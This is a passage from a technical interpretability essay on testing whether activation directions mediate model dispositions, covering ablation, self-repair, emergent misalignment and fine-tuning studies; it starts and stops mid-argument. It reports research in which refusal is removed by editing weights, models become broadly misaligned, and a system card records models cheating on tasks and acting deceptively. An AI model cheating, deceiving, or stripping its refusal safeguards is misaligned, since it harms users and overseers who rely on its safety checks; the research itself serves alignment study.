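If removing both routes lowers the behavior by 100 points, subtracting the drops from removing each route alone gives 100 − 0 − 0 = 100 points when either route is enough, 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 points when both are necessary, and 100 − 50 − 50 = 0 points when each contributes half.

Addition tests have the opposite limitation. On a prompt where the behavior is absent, adding A alone produces the behavior if either route is enough, but not if both are necessary. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore combine removal and addition tests to distinguish these cases.

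Both arrangements occur in real models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) scores how far ablations move a model's next-token probabilities, with zero meaning no change. In one group of six neurons, removing any single neuron left the score at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six present, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. In another group, removing one particular neuron raised the score from 0.05 to 7.37. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) studies models on simple tasks such as sorting a sequence. Removing a set of early-layer components together did 14 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

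Redundancy also makes it easy to explain away a failed test. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) links a small set of attention heads to both sycophancy and lying. In a 70-billion-parameter model, removing these heads (57 of 5,120) had no clear effect, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. This explanation is plausible because ablating a direction in the same model did have an effect. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical in every measurement of the intact model. To tell them apart, a researcher has to remove the component that the backup would replace.

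A positive interaction doesn't always mean that one route is a backup for the other. Suppose that a model's log-odds of refusing are −2 without either route and that each route adds 3. The refusal rate is then 12% with neither route, 73% with one and 98% with both. Removing one route lowers the refusal rate by 25 points and removing both lowers it by 86, which looks like redundancy, but their effects are additive in log-odds. The interaction is therefore worth calculating in both probabilities and log-odds.

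With more than two routes, each subset of two or more can have its own interaction, and ten routes have 1,013 such subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on completing a sentence with the right name. Ablating only the 26 attention heads in the known circuit reduced the model's preference for that name more than ablating all 144 heads did. With those 26 gone, the other heads must on balance have been shifting the output toward the wrong name.

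Ablating two directions one after the other can fail to remove both if they aren't at right angles. For example, if the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), ablating the first from the activation (5, 5) gives (0, 5). Ablating the second then gives (−2.4, 1.8), which again has a component along the first direction. Replacing the second direction with the part of it at right angles to the first, before ablating both, avoids this problem. The matched random control should also remove two directions.

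### Self-repair

A parallel route may have been contributing all along, or it may contribute more because of the ablation. Researchers call the second possibility self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport an athlete plays. The experimenters replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured the logit of the model's top answer (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities). When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that increased its support for the answer. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less.

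*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the paper counts the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

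Part of this repair is a side effect of normalization. Before choosing a token, the model rescales its activation to a standard length. Removing a component usually shortens the activation, so rescaling enlarges everything left, including any other support for the same token. Rushing and Nanda estimate this effect at roughly 30%, but they describe the figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the repair. Directional ablation never lengthens an activation, so it can cause the same kind of enlargement.

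Another part of self-repair comes from components that were opposing the head. Suppose that an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. If a researcher removes the head, the subtraction stops too, so the logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1. The 0.7 difference counts as self-repair, although no other component has started producing the head's effect.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda doubted, and that it works like this subtraction. They had four models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the statement's effect on the verdict. They changed those neurons' activations step by step from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite truth value,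 and measured how later components responded. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas an emergency backup would do nothing at first and then switch on. Of those 68, 52 worked against the change. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response. The evidence is good for this task, but it covers only true-or-false verdicts read from a single token.

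Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition in unedited models. In five of seven model families, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer sometimes wrote in that output's direction instead of against it. This mechanism can't explain every case of self-repair, because GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions and researchers first documented self-repair in GPT-2 Small.

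The best test for self-repair is to stop the suspected backups from responding to the removal. Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small, using the name-completion task. Removing the three main heads that write the right name lowered that name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their outputs from the unedited run reduced the lead by a further 0.57. If the backups had been a parallel route that didn't respond to the removal, holding their outputs fixed would have changed nothing.

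Researchers should hold only the suspected backups at their unedited values. Some later components normally pass on the signal from the ablated part, and holding those fixed as well would preserve the signal that the ablation should remove.

Ablating a direction at every layer prevents later layers from restoring the activation's component along it, so any self-repair has to use other directions. After a narrower ablation, the researcher should check whether the component comes back. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes such a recovery in a model that runs its activations through the same layers several times. Ablating one concept's direction during only the second pass changed none of the answers, because later passes rebuilt the component. Later passes could not fully rebuild what an ablation of ten directions removed.

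### Removing part of an effect

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) measured how much of an effect depends on one direction, with unusually thorough controls. Qwen3.6-27B read a short passage and a table pairing four languages with symbols, then had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt whose passage was in another language, then measured how often the model answered with the symbol that the original prompt's table gave for that other language. This symbol didn't appear in the other prompt, so the model couldn't have copied it from there.

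Mazaheri then repeated the swap while removing one direction, an estimate of how the activation at that layer promotes the other language's name. At layer 39, this lowered the rate of answers naming the other language by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on how Mazaheri paired the prompts. At layer 42, it lowered the rate by 8 to 15 points. Overall, removing the direction reduced the effect by 19% to 46%.

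The controls at layer 39 had almost no effect. Removing a random direction, scaled to remove as much of the activation, changed the rate by at most 1.3 points. Removing the directions for other languages changed it by at most 1.7 points on average, and by 4.2 points for the worst one. The language directions overlap considerably, with an average cosine of 0.50, but the result held when Mazaheri removed only the part of the direction that the other languages don't share.

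At least half of the effect survived removal of the direction, and Mazaheri doesn't know what produces the remainder. Mazaheri therefore writes that the behavior "runs through" the direction, but does not claim that the language variable mediates it.

Avoiding the word "mediated" is more cautious than its statistical sense requires. A mediator needs to carry only part of an effect, as aspirin did in the drug example, and the paper's limitations section calls the mediation "partial". But many readers take "mediated by a single direction" to mean that nothing else matters, so avoiding the word is reasonable. "Runs through" can give the same impression. It would be clearer to state the share and the experiment: "removing this direction at layer 39 or 42 eliminated 19% to 46% of the effect of swapping the activations."

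Another result from the study suggests how a behavior can survive an edit that initially works. When Mazaheri swapped activations at layer 33, no trace of the other language remained in later layers. Swaps at layer 36 kept about half of their effect, and swaps from layer 39 onward kept nearly all of it. Mazaheri favors the explanation that later layers attended to the passage, which was still in its original language, and recomputed the original answer. Later layers might instead have simply overwritten the edit. Blocking their attention to the passage would help decide between these explanations, but Mazaheri didn't run that test.

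### Text that carries the signal

The model's own words can have the same effect as the passage, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If an ablation starts after a model has written "Before I answer, could you tell me", the model will probably finish the question even if the direction caused it to begin asking. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so they produce much more text that can carry a disposition forward.

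Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four of these models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. They sampled five pieces of reasoning for each prompt and five answers for each piece. Answers to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same reasoning. The pieces of reasoning differed only through random sampling, so this is close to a randomized experiment, and it shows that the written reasoning affects whether the model refuses. The effect was concentrated in some prompts, because the models always refused others. Ablating a single direction also reduced refusal less reliably than in models that answer directly, and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

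Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separately varied the activations and the written reasoning of a reasoning model. Changing either one affected refusal even when the other was held fixed, but neither accounted for all of it. They conclude that the two carry refusal jointly. They studied only one model and did not test which statements in the reasoning matter.

The written reasoning and the activation direction may both carry a disposition without being independent mechanisms. The direction might influence the reasoning as the model writes it, and reading that reasoning might then restore the activation's component along the same direction when the model answers. To separate their effects on tool use, for example, a researcher could collect reasoning written with and without the ablation, then have the model continue from each kind with and without the ablation.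 Comparing the rates of tool use in these four conditions would allow the researcher to estimate the effect of the text, the effect of the activations, and their interaction.

Recovery can depend on a model's internal state as well as on the text already written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic while they were generating text. Llama-3.3 70B occasionally wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the subject while the steering was still on. Recent on-topic text accounted for only part of this resistance, and switching off 26 internal features reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%.

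### Nonlinear encoding

Two groups of activations can have the same average and still differ in a way that only a nonlinear probe can detect. If a model encodes part of a disposition this way and the rest along a single direction, ablating that direction leaves the nonlinear part intact.

To look for such a signal, a researcher can first remove everything a linear probe can find, using the refit check to confirm that nothing linear remains. A small nonlinear probe can then test whether the ablated activations still predict the behavior on new prompts. If they do, the information is there, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. To test that, the researcher can keep the ablation in place and replace the rest of the activation with the corresponding part from a closely matched prompt that doesn't trigger the behavior. If the behavior then disappears, the model was using something that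 no linear probe could read.

The prompts have to match closely because the swap also transfers everything else that differs between them. If the swap has little or no effect, that doesn't mean the encoding was absent because, as Mazaheri points out, the substitution itself may destroy an early encoding.

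## Testing whether the result holds through further training

A causal test is run on a model with one particular set of weights. But developers usually keep training a model after someone has studied it, and customers adapt it to their own tasks. This further training, called fine-tuning, can change both the weights that write a direction into the residual stream and the weights that respond to it.

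It raises three questions:

- Does the old direction still mediate the disposition after fine-tuning?
- Does blocking a direction during training stop the disposition from forming?
- Does a disposition return by another route after a researcher has removed it?

A model might need a direction to learn a behavior but not to produce it afterwards, so testing the direction's role during training can give a different answer from testing it after training.

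### Does the old direction still mediate?

A researcher repeats the removal and addition tests on the retrained model, using the old direction unchanged. Computing a new direction with the same method and prompts also helps. If ablating the old direction no longer affects the behavior but ablating the new one does, a different direction now mediates the behavior. If neither ablation has an effect, the behavior may no longer depend on a single direction at that layer, or the new direction may be a poor estimate.

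Studies so far have run only part of this test. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* covers the prediction part. It computes a refusal direction in each of eight chat models, using the method of Arditi and colleagues, and keeps that direction fixed. It then fine-tunes the models on harmless data, such as everyday instructions and math problems, and measures the original direction in 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

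In the versions that refused less, harmful and harmless requests were typically 43% as far apart along the old direction as before, relative to the spread within each group, compared with 88% in the other versions. The experimenters also used a frozen probe at the end of the prompt to compare individual requests within the weakened models. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the harmful requests that the weakened models still refused scored about 0.62, and those they complied with scored about 0.39.

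We would expect this if the old direction still mediated refusal and fine-tuning had lowered the coordinate. But fine-tuning also disturbs unrelated information at this token. A frozen probe for request length kept only 58% of its separation in the weakened models and 72% in the others. The paper makes no causal claim. A direct test would be to restore the coordinate to its original value in a weakened model on harmful prompts and check whether refusal returns.

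A direction can also stay in use while its effect changes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, compares the model before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers cut transcripts off just before a misaligned action and had both versions continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions were more common after post-training, while deception and destructive actions were slightly less common.

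Anthropic tried to trace these changes to individual features, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder. This was difficult because the features' causal effects often changed during post-training. A feature's effect under steering also didn't clearly correlate with the change in how active it was. The card gives no figures for either finding.

Further training can change how strongly activations affect behavior, which makes it hard to explain behavior from activations alone. Suppose each unit of a coordinate raises a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and fine-tuning lowers the coordinate by 2 units. If nothing else changed, refusal should fall by 20 points. But if fine-tuning also altered the later layers so that each unit adds only 4 points, that prediction will be wrong however accurately the researcher measured the coordinate.

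Some of the changes may come from a nonlinear response to steering rather than from altered later layers. In the same system card, moderate steering toward features linked to rule-breaking sometimes made misconduct more common, while stronger steering led the model to refuse. If training raises such a feature's usual activation, the same amount of steering could have the opposite effect even though the later layers respond exactly as before.

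Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, give a more precise example. They studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, mainly in Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on insecure code. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Drake and Eberstadt computed a "persona" direction as the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers.

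Adding this direction to the base model made 6.3% of its answers to new questions misaligned, compared with 3.4% for a random vector of the same length. But in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, it produced one misaligned answer in 800 on those questions and none in 800 on the standard ones. At the same strength, a different persona vector, built from the instruction-tuned model, raised the rate to 11.5%. The instruction-tuned model could therefore be steered into giving misaligned answers, but not with the direction that worked in its base model. A successful addition test in one version of a model is weak evidence about another.

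The same caution applies to removing a direction. In a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own persona direction reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction had no effect. Ablating the direction found in the insecure-code models didn't remove the behavior. Even repeated training runs on the same insecure code gave somewhat different directions, with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 after correcting for correlations between activation entries.

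Some directions keep their effect through further training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on the final versions of three models, using refusal directions found at successive stages of a safety-training method. In each model, four to six directions could still push compliance with harmless requests below 80% when added, and two or three could push it below 10%. Seven or eight per model were still more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. These results cover prediction and addition but not removal, so the final models may not need any one of these directions to refuse.

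### Does blocking a direction stop the disposition from forming?

This is also a question about mediation, but the cause is now the training data instead of the prompt. The mediator is the coordinate during training, and the effect is the finished model's disposition.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, chose the mediator before training any misaligned model. Nadaf ran the same answer through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference between the activations reflected how the prompt had described the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated fields and found that the resulting directions overlapped far more than chance would predict. The shared part formed a subspace, a small set of directions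 that Nadaf could remove or add as a group.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice in one field and tested it on unrelated questions. A judge model rated each answer, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent. These are the main results:

| Experiment | Persona subspace | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from activations throughout training | Misalignment falls from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace |
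| Remove it from activations after training | 36% of the misalignment disappears | No reduction with a random subspace |
| Add it to the model before fine-tuning | Misalignment rises from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Remove it from the weight updates | Misalignment reaches 26.6% | 26.7% with ordinary updates |

In the addition test, misalignment was 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% at the four doses. At least 98% of the answers were coherent at every dose, so incoherence doesn't explain the high rates. It isn't very surprising, though, that a subspace built from descriptions of reckless speakers can make a model reckless. The removal experiments provide better evidence about whether fine-tuning uses the subspace.

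Removing the subspace had a much larger effect during training than after it. Removal throughout training left no misaligned answers, whereas the 36% reduction from removal after training would lower the rate from 27.7% to about 18%. The subspace therefore seems to matter much more for acquiring the disposition than for expressing it. But Nadaf can't rule out that removal after training was just a weaker intervention. The 36% figure also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 17% to 52%.

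Changing the weight updates with a similar aim had no effect. An optimizer uses the gradient to update each weight, and Nadaf deleted the part of the gradient that would have changed how the trained matrices write along the subspace. One likely reason this failed is that a matrix's output depends on its input as well as its weights. A matrix *W* with input *z* writes *r·*(*Wz*) along a direction *r*, so training can change this coordinate by changing *z*, even if the part of *W* that writes along *r* stays fixed. The comparison is imperfect because the activation experiment trained seven kinds of matrix and the gradient experiment trained only two.

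A more serious problem is that the model with the subspace blocked never learned its training task. Nadaf had required in advance that its rate of bad advice in the trained field be within 5 percentage points of the unblocked model's. Instead, blocking reduced the rate from 90.2% to zero. Since the model didn't learn to give bad advice even in that field, we would not expect it to give bad advice elsewhere.

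Reckless advice in one field may be part of the broad disposition, in which case removing the subspace should prevent both. Nadaf's measurements can't show whether this is so, because both rates were calculated from the same alignment ratings. Anything that improved all the answers would automatically lower the score on the bad-advice task. A model trained on harmless data under the same block kept a perfect score on its task, but Nadaf doesn't treat this as independent evidence because that score also came from the alignment ratings.

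The random control also matched the number of directions removed, but not how much of the activation they carried, so it may have been a much smaller edit. The subspace overlapped with a direction associated with acting as an assistant, but Nadaf ruled out that overlap as the explanation, because misalignment was still 0.0% when Nadaf blocked only the part that didn't overlap. All of these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model instead of changing all its weights. They are good evidence that this subspace matters in this model, but not that emergent misalignment generally depends on one like it.

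Other researchers have prevented broad misalignment while preserving the narrow task. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning* in 2025, in which researchers project chosen directions out of the activations during training and then test the model without the projection. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter coding model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. Because Casademunt and colleagues found their directions by comparing the original model with an already misaligned one, their experiment is weaker evidence than Nadaf's that the mediator existed before fine-tuning, but it still tests whether training depends on those directions.

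Drake and Eberstadt used a similar method with only their persona direction. Without blocking, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA led to 4.75% misaligned answers. Blocking the persona direction lowered this to 1.6%, while blocking a random direction left it at 4.4%. The two blocked models still wrote insecure code at similar rates, 8.0% and 10.4%. The reduction held across three training runs. It is easier to interpret than Nadaf's because the model had still learned something from the narrow data. But the direction can't have been essential, since some misalignment formed without it.

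### Why the sign of a training-time push matters

A researcher can also steer a model during training instead of blocking a direction. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a trait's direction, which counterintuitively prevents the trait.

Suppose that the model's usual coordinate along the trait direction is 1, and that fitting the training data requires a coordinate of 5. Ordinary training changes the weights to supply the missing 4. If a researcher adds 4 during training, the weights don't need to supply anything, and the coordinate returns to 1 when steering stops. If the researcher subtracts 4, the weights have to supply 8, and the coordinate ends up at 9:

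| Steering during training | Amount the weights supply | Coordinate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 |
| Add 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract 4 | 8 | 9 |

Projection instead sets the coordinate to zero whatever the weights are, so training can't reduce the loss by raising or lowering it at that point in the model.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested the "add" case independently in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They computed an "evil" vector by comparing answers under a malicious system prompt with answers under a helpful one, then added it while fine-tuning on harmful code or advice. In supervised training, where a model learns to imitate written answers, this prevented broad misalignment very well and kept the answers coherent, but the model also learned less of the narrow harmful task. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns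 from scores on its own answers, adding the vector could stop the model from learning the task at all, possibly because the model rarely produced a good answer to learn from while the vector was pushing it toward bad ones.

Drake and Eberstadt tested the "subtract" case by fine-tuning on bad medical advice while steering away from the persona direction. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The increase appeared in all three training runs at each size. Steering with random vectors of the same length did not raise misalignment above the unsteered rate. The direction therefore affects what training produces, even though steering away from it strengthened the disposition.

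They attribute the increase mainly to the training data. Insecure code is covertly harmful, since nothing in the examples indicates that the code is bad. They argue that adopting a misaligned persona is a shortcut to fitting this data, and that blocking the shortcut leads the optimizer to learn the narrow task in another way. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, and they think the persona direction is then part of a larger solution that the optimizer rebuilds when the direction is suppressed. They conclude that removing a direction during training can backfire with openly harmful data.

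But their experiments differ in more than the data. The insecure-code experiment used projection and trained with LoRA, while the medical-advice experiment used subtraction and changed all the weights. The arithmetic above predicts the reversal from subtraction alone. Nadaf's projection, by contrast, prevented misalignment from bad advice, which is also openly harmful. The type of data may still matter, but a fair test would compare projection and subtraction on the same medical data with the same training method.

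Drake and Eberstadt also steered toward the persona direction while fine-tuning all the weights on insecure code. This produced 0.50% misaligned answers, the same as without steering. They take this as evidence that steering along a direction during training isn't enough to install a disposition. However, adding the direction should reduce how much training shifts the weights toward producing it, as it does in *Persona Vectors*. There was therefore little reason to expect steering to install the disposition, so the result doesn't count against the direction as a mediator.

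### Does a removed disposition return by another route?

Testing this requires removing a disposition and then training the model. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this with five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* In one experiment, they reduced refusal by removing some or all of the weights' output along a refusal direction. In the other, they amplified a direction for brief answers. They then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary data, with no constraint to preserve the edits.

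These are the refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts:

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised training | Edited, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Glass and colleagues summarize these with a measure called preservation:

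preservation = (original rate − retrained rate) / (original rate − edited rate)

For Llama-3.1 8B, the edit kept (96 − 51)/(96 − 1) = 47% of its effect after supervised training, so the model regained 53% of the refusal it had lost. On average, models regained 69% of their lost refusal under supervised training and 2% under reinforcement learning.

The edit for brevity lasted better. It shortened answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61, and they averaged 69 tokens after supervised training and 59 after reinforcement learning. After supervised training, the three Llama models kept the full effect, while Qwen3 lost most of it and SOLAR lost all of it.

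The difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning may come entirely from the data and settings, which Glass and colleagues did not keep the same. They warn against comparing the two methods. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were written refusals, which directly taught the models to refuse. The reinforcement learning data included harmful prompts, but the only pressure to refuse them came from a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. The supervised data contained little that would encourage long answers, which may be why brevity mostly survived. To test this explanation, a researcher would have to vary the share of refusals while keeping everything else the same.

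They also trained the unedited models on the same supervised data. Average refusal in these models rose only from 90% to 94%, so most of the increase in the edited models was a recovery from the edit. SOLAR was an exception, because refusal in its unedited version rose from 60% to 79%. Its edited version reached only 62% after the same training, so some of the edit's effect had survived. Comparing that 62% with the original model's 60% would have suggested a complete recovery.

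The second measure, the *vector recovery ratio*, shows how much of the edit the training reversed:

recovery ratio = (|*r·W*_retrained| − |*r·W*_edited|) / (|*r·W*_original| − |*r·W*_edited|)

*W* is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, *r·W* is the vector of weights that determine what it writes along *r*, and the vertical bars denote that vector's length. A ratio of 0 means that the weights can write no more strongly along *r* than they could just after the edit, and a ratio of 1 means that they have regained their original strength. The ratio averaged 0.004 over all 20 runs and about 0.01 in the supervised refusal runs, even though refusal had regained most of its lost effect in those runs.

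Glass and colleagues infer that the models worked around the edit by using other pathways. That is plausible, since we have already seen that models can have redundant routes to a behavior. But a low recovery ratio is also compatible with a full return of the old route. Suppose that a matrix writes along *r* with weights (1, 100), and that harmful requests produce the input (1, 0). The matrix then writes 1 along *r*. The edit sets both weights to zero, and training restores only the first. The matrix again writes 1 along *r* for a harmful request, exactly as before, but the recovery ratio is

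1/√(1² + 100²) ≈ 0.01

The ratio can therefore be only 1% even after a complete recovery, if training restores just the few weights that matter for refusal. Glass and colleagues also found that training changed the weights along *r* 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but the changes had an average cosine of only 0.07 with the original pattern of weights. In the example, the cosine is 0.01 despite the recovery, so a low cosine can't rule out that training restored the old route either.

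They didn't test whether the old direction still mediates the recovered behavior, though they suspect it doesn't. A researcher could measure the coordinate along *r* on harmful prompts in the retrained model and then ablate *r* again. If the coordinate has returned and the second ablation reduces refusal, training has at least partly restored *r*'s role in refusal. If refusal persists with *r* ablated at every layer and token, it must depend on something else.

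In another study, a disposition returned while a block was still in place. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder to find features that could both cause and repair misalignment in Llama-3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice or vulnerable code with a penalty whenever one of these features moved past its value in the original model in the misaligned direction. If misalignment goes with higher values of a feature, for example, the penalty is

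max(0, current activation − original activation)²

The penalty does not apply to lower activations. Averaged over six kinds of training data, it reduced broad misalignment by 93% and performance on the narrow task by only about 4%. This is much better evidence than Nadaf's that training can produce the narrow behavior without the broad one.

With longer training, however, misalignment returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence consistent with rerouting through other features or layers. Nadaf describes a similar failure in *Persona Vectors*, where training with a penalty on a trait's direction led the model to represent the trait along other directions. But Nadaf also reports that with full projection, misalignment was still absent after a second pass through the training data. A penalty may be easier to get around because it discourages use of the direction without preventing it.

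The weight edits that Nadaf tried after training failed in a different way, because they never removed the disposition. The first was meant to separate broad misalignment from the ability to portray a bad character, but it reduced the portrayal more than the misalignment. The second subtracted the part of the fine-tuning update that lay in the persona subspace, but this was only 0.3% of the update, and misalignment didn't fall. The third removed the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream. When Nadaf then added the subspace back to the activations, misalignment appeared at the same dose as in the unedited model.

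That last result shows that later layers still responded to the subspace, but because Nadaf supplied the subspace, it doesn't show that the model would have produced it unaided. More tellingly, when Nadaf recomputed the subspace in the edited model, about 97% of it lay in the region the edit was supposed to have cleared, so the model could still represent the persona there. All three attempts translated the subspace into weights in the same way, so a better translation might work. Nadaf also judged the attempts by the probabilities the model gave to prewritten answers, not by answers the model wrote itself.

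A disposition can also seem to be gone because the test prompts don't trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training afterwards on helpful and harmless answers, and *inoculation prompting*, which asks for the bad behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it unprompted. All three could appear to work on standard questions, but the models were still broadly misaligned when the context resembled the original harmful training data. A researcher checking whether a disposition has returned should therefore include prompts like those in the harmful data, and repeat the ablation on any prompts that bring the behavior back.

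## Showing that a disposition is distributed

Researchers often call a disposition distributed when they can't find a single direction that accounts for it. Literally, the word means only that no single direction carries the disposition. That can be true in several ways, and removing or adding directions should give a different result in each case.

### What "distributed" can mean

A model's tendency to call tools might depend on *several dimensions together*, such as how hard the arithmetic looks and how much precision the user seems to want, with each adding something. It might have *redundant directions*, any one of which is enough. It might depend on *different directions for different triggers*, one for arithmetic and another for questions about recent news. Or the signal might be *spread over layers or tokens*, so that an edit in any one place misses most of it.

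The model might also use a *curved encoding*. Suppose four kinds of prompt trigger the behavior and put the activation at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) or (0, −1), while all other prompts leave it at (0, 0). The triggering prompts also average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. Ablating the first coordinate stops the behavior on two kinds of prompt and has no effect on the other two. Adding (1, 0) produces the behavior when the activation starts at (0, 0) but stops it when the activation starts at (−1, 0).

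| Form of distribution | Ablating one direction | Ablating all relevant directions | Adding one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several dimensions together | Partial drop on most prompts | Behavior disappears | Partial effect |
| Redundant directions | Little or no drop | Behavior disappears | Full effect |
| Different directions for different triggers | Behavior disappears for one kind of prompt | Behavior disappears for every kind | Behavior appears, perhaps in the form typical of that trigger |
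| Curved encoding | Behavior disappears on some prompts only | Behavior disappears if the removed subspace contains the whole curve | Produces the behavior on some prompts and cancels it on others |
| Spread over layers or tokens | Little drop if the edit covers one place | Behavior disappears if the edit covers every place | Weak or short-lived effect from one place |

These are idealized patterns, and a real model could combine several of them.

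### Why a failed search is weak evidence

If a disposition is distributed, a search for one direction should fail. But the search can also fail because the researcher used too few prompts, chose the wrong layer, or found a direction that mostly represents a confound. In Gemma-2, for example, the refusal direction worked only after a researcher corrected it for confounds.

Suppose a researcher initially thinks a single direction is as likely as not to mediate the disposition. The search would fail 95% of the time if no such direction existed and 50% of the time if one did. After a failure, the probability that the disposition is distributed is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. If the researcher had first shown that the same procedure finds known directions in similar models 90% of the time, the probability would be 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%.

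Reblitz-Richardson searched for a direction that mediates refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and did not find one. The test used varied held-out requests that the model normally refuses. Ablating a direction computed at the end of the prompt changed 4% of the refusals into coherent compliance, and ablating one from the last token of the model's reasoning changed none. Ablating a direction averaged over the whole reasoning removed 88% of the refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

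Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that refusal in GPT-OSS is distributed. The study shows that three reasonable directions failed, and its coherence check kept the 88% from being mistaken for a success. But an optimized direction might have worked, and the study doesn't identify a larger set of directions whose removal stops refusal while keeping the output coherent.

Some evidence suggests that the signal is spread over tokens. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that described a benign request as harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. Reasoning that excused a harmful request ended the refusal in six of ten cases, and in five of ten when repeated. So the written reasoning can determine whether the model refuses. But it isn't clear that the reasoning acts through the refusal direction. The excusing text shifted the coordinate along that direction by about one standard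 deviation, but the shift was at least as large along about one in five random directions with matched variance.

### What positive evidence looks like

A researcher can remove directions one at a time and plot how the behavior changes. Suppose a model refuses every harmful prompt in a test, and the researcher removes up to four directions at right angles to one another. The refusal rates might look like this:

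| What carries refusal | None removed | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first direction alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four redundant directions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Four directions contributing equally | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| One direction for each of four kinds of prompt | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| One direction split among four poor estimates | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

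The last three rows are identical, so a gradual decline alone can't show that refusal is distributed. Reporting refusal rates separately for each kind of prompt would identify the case where each kind has its own direction, because each step would eliminate refusal of one kind and leave the remaining kinds at 100%.

The last row is the easiest to misread. Suppose that refusal depends only on the coordinate along

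*t* = (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ + *b*₄)/2

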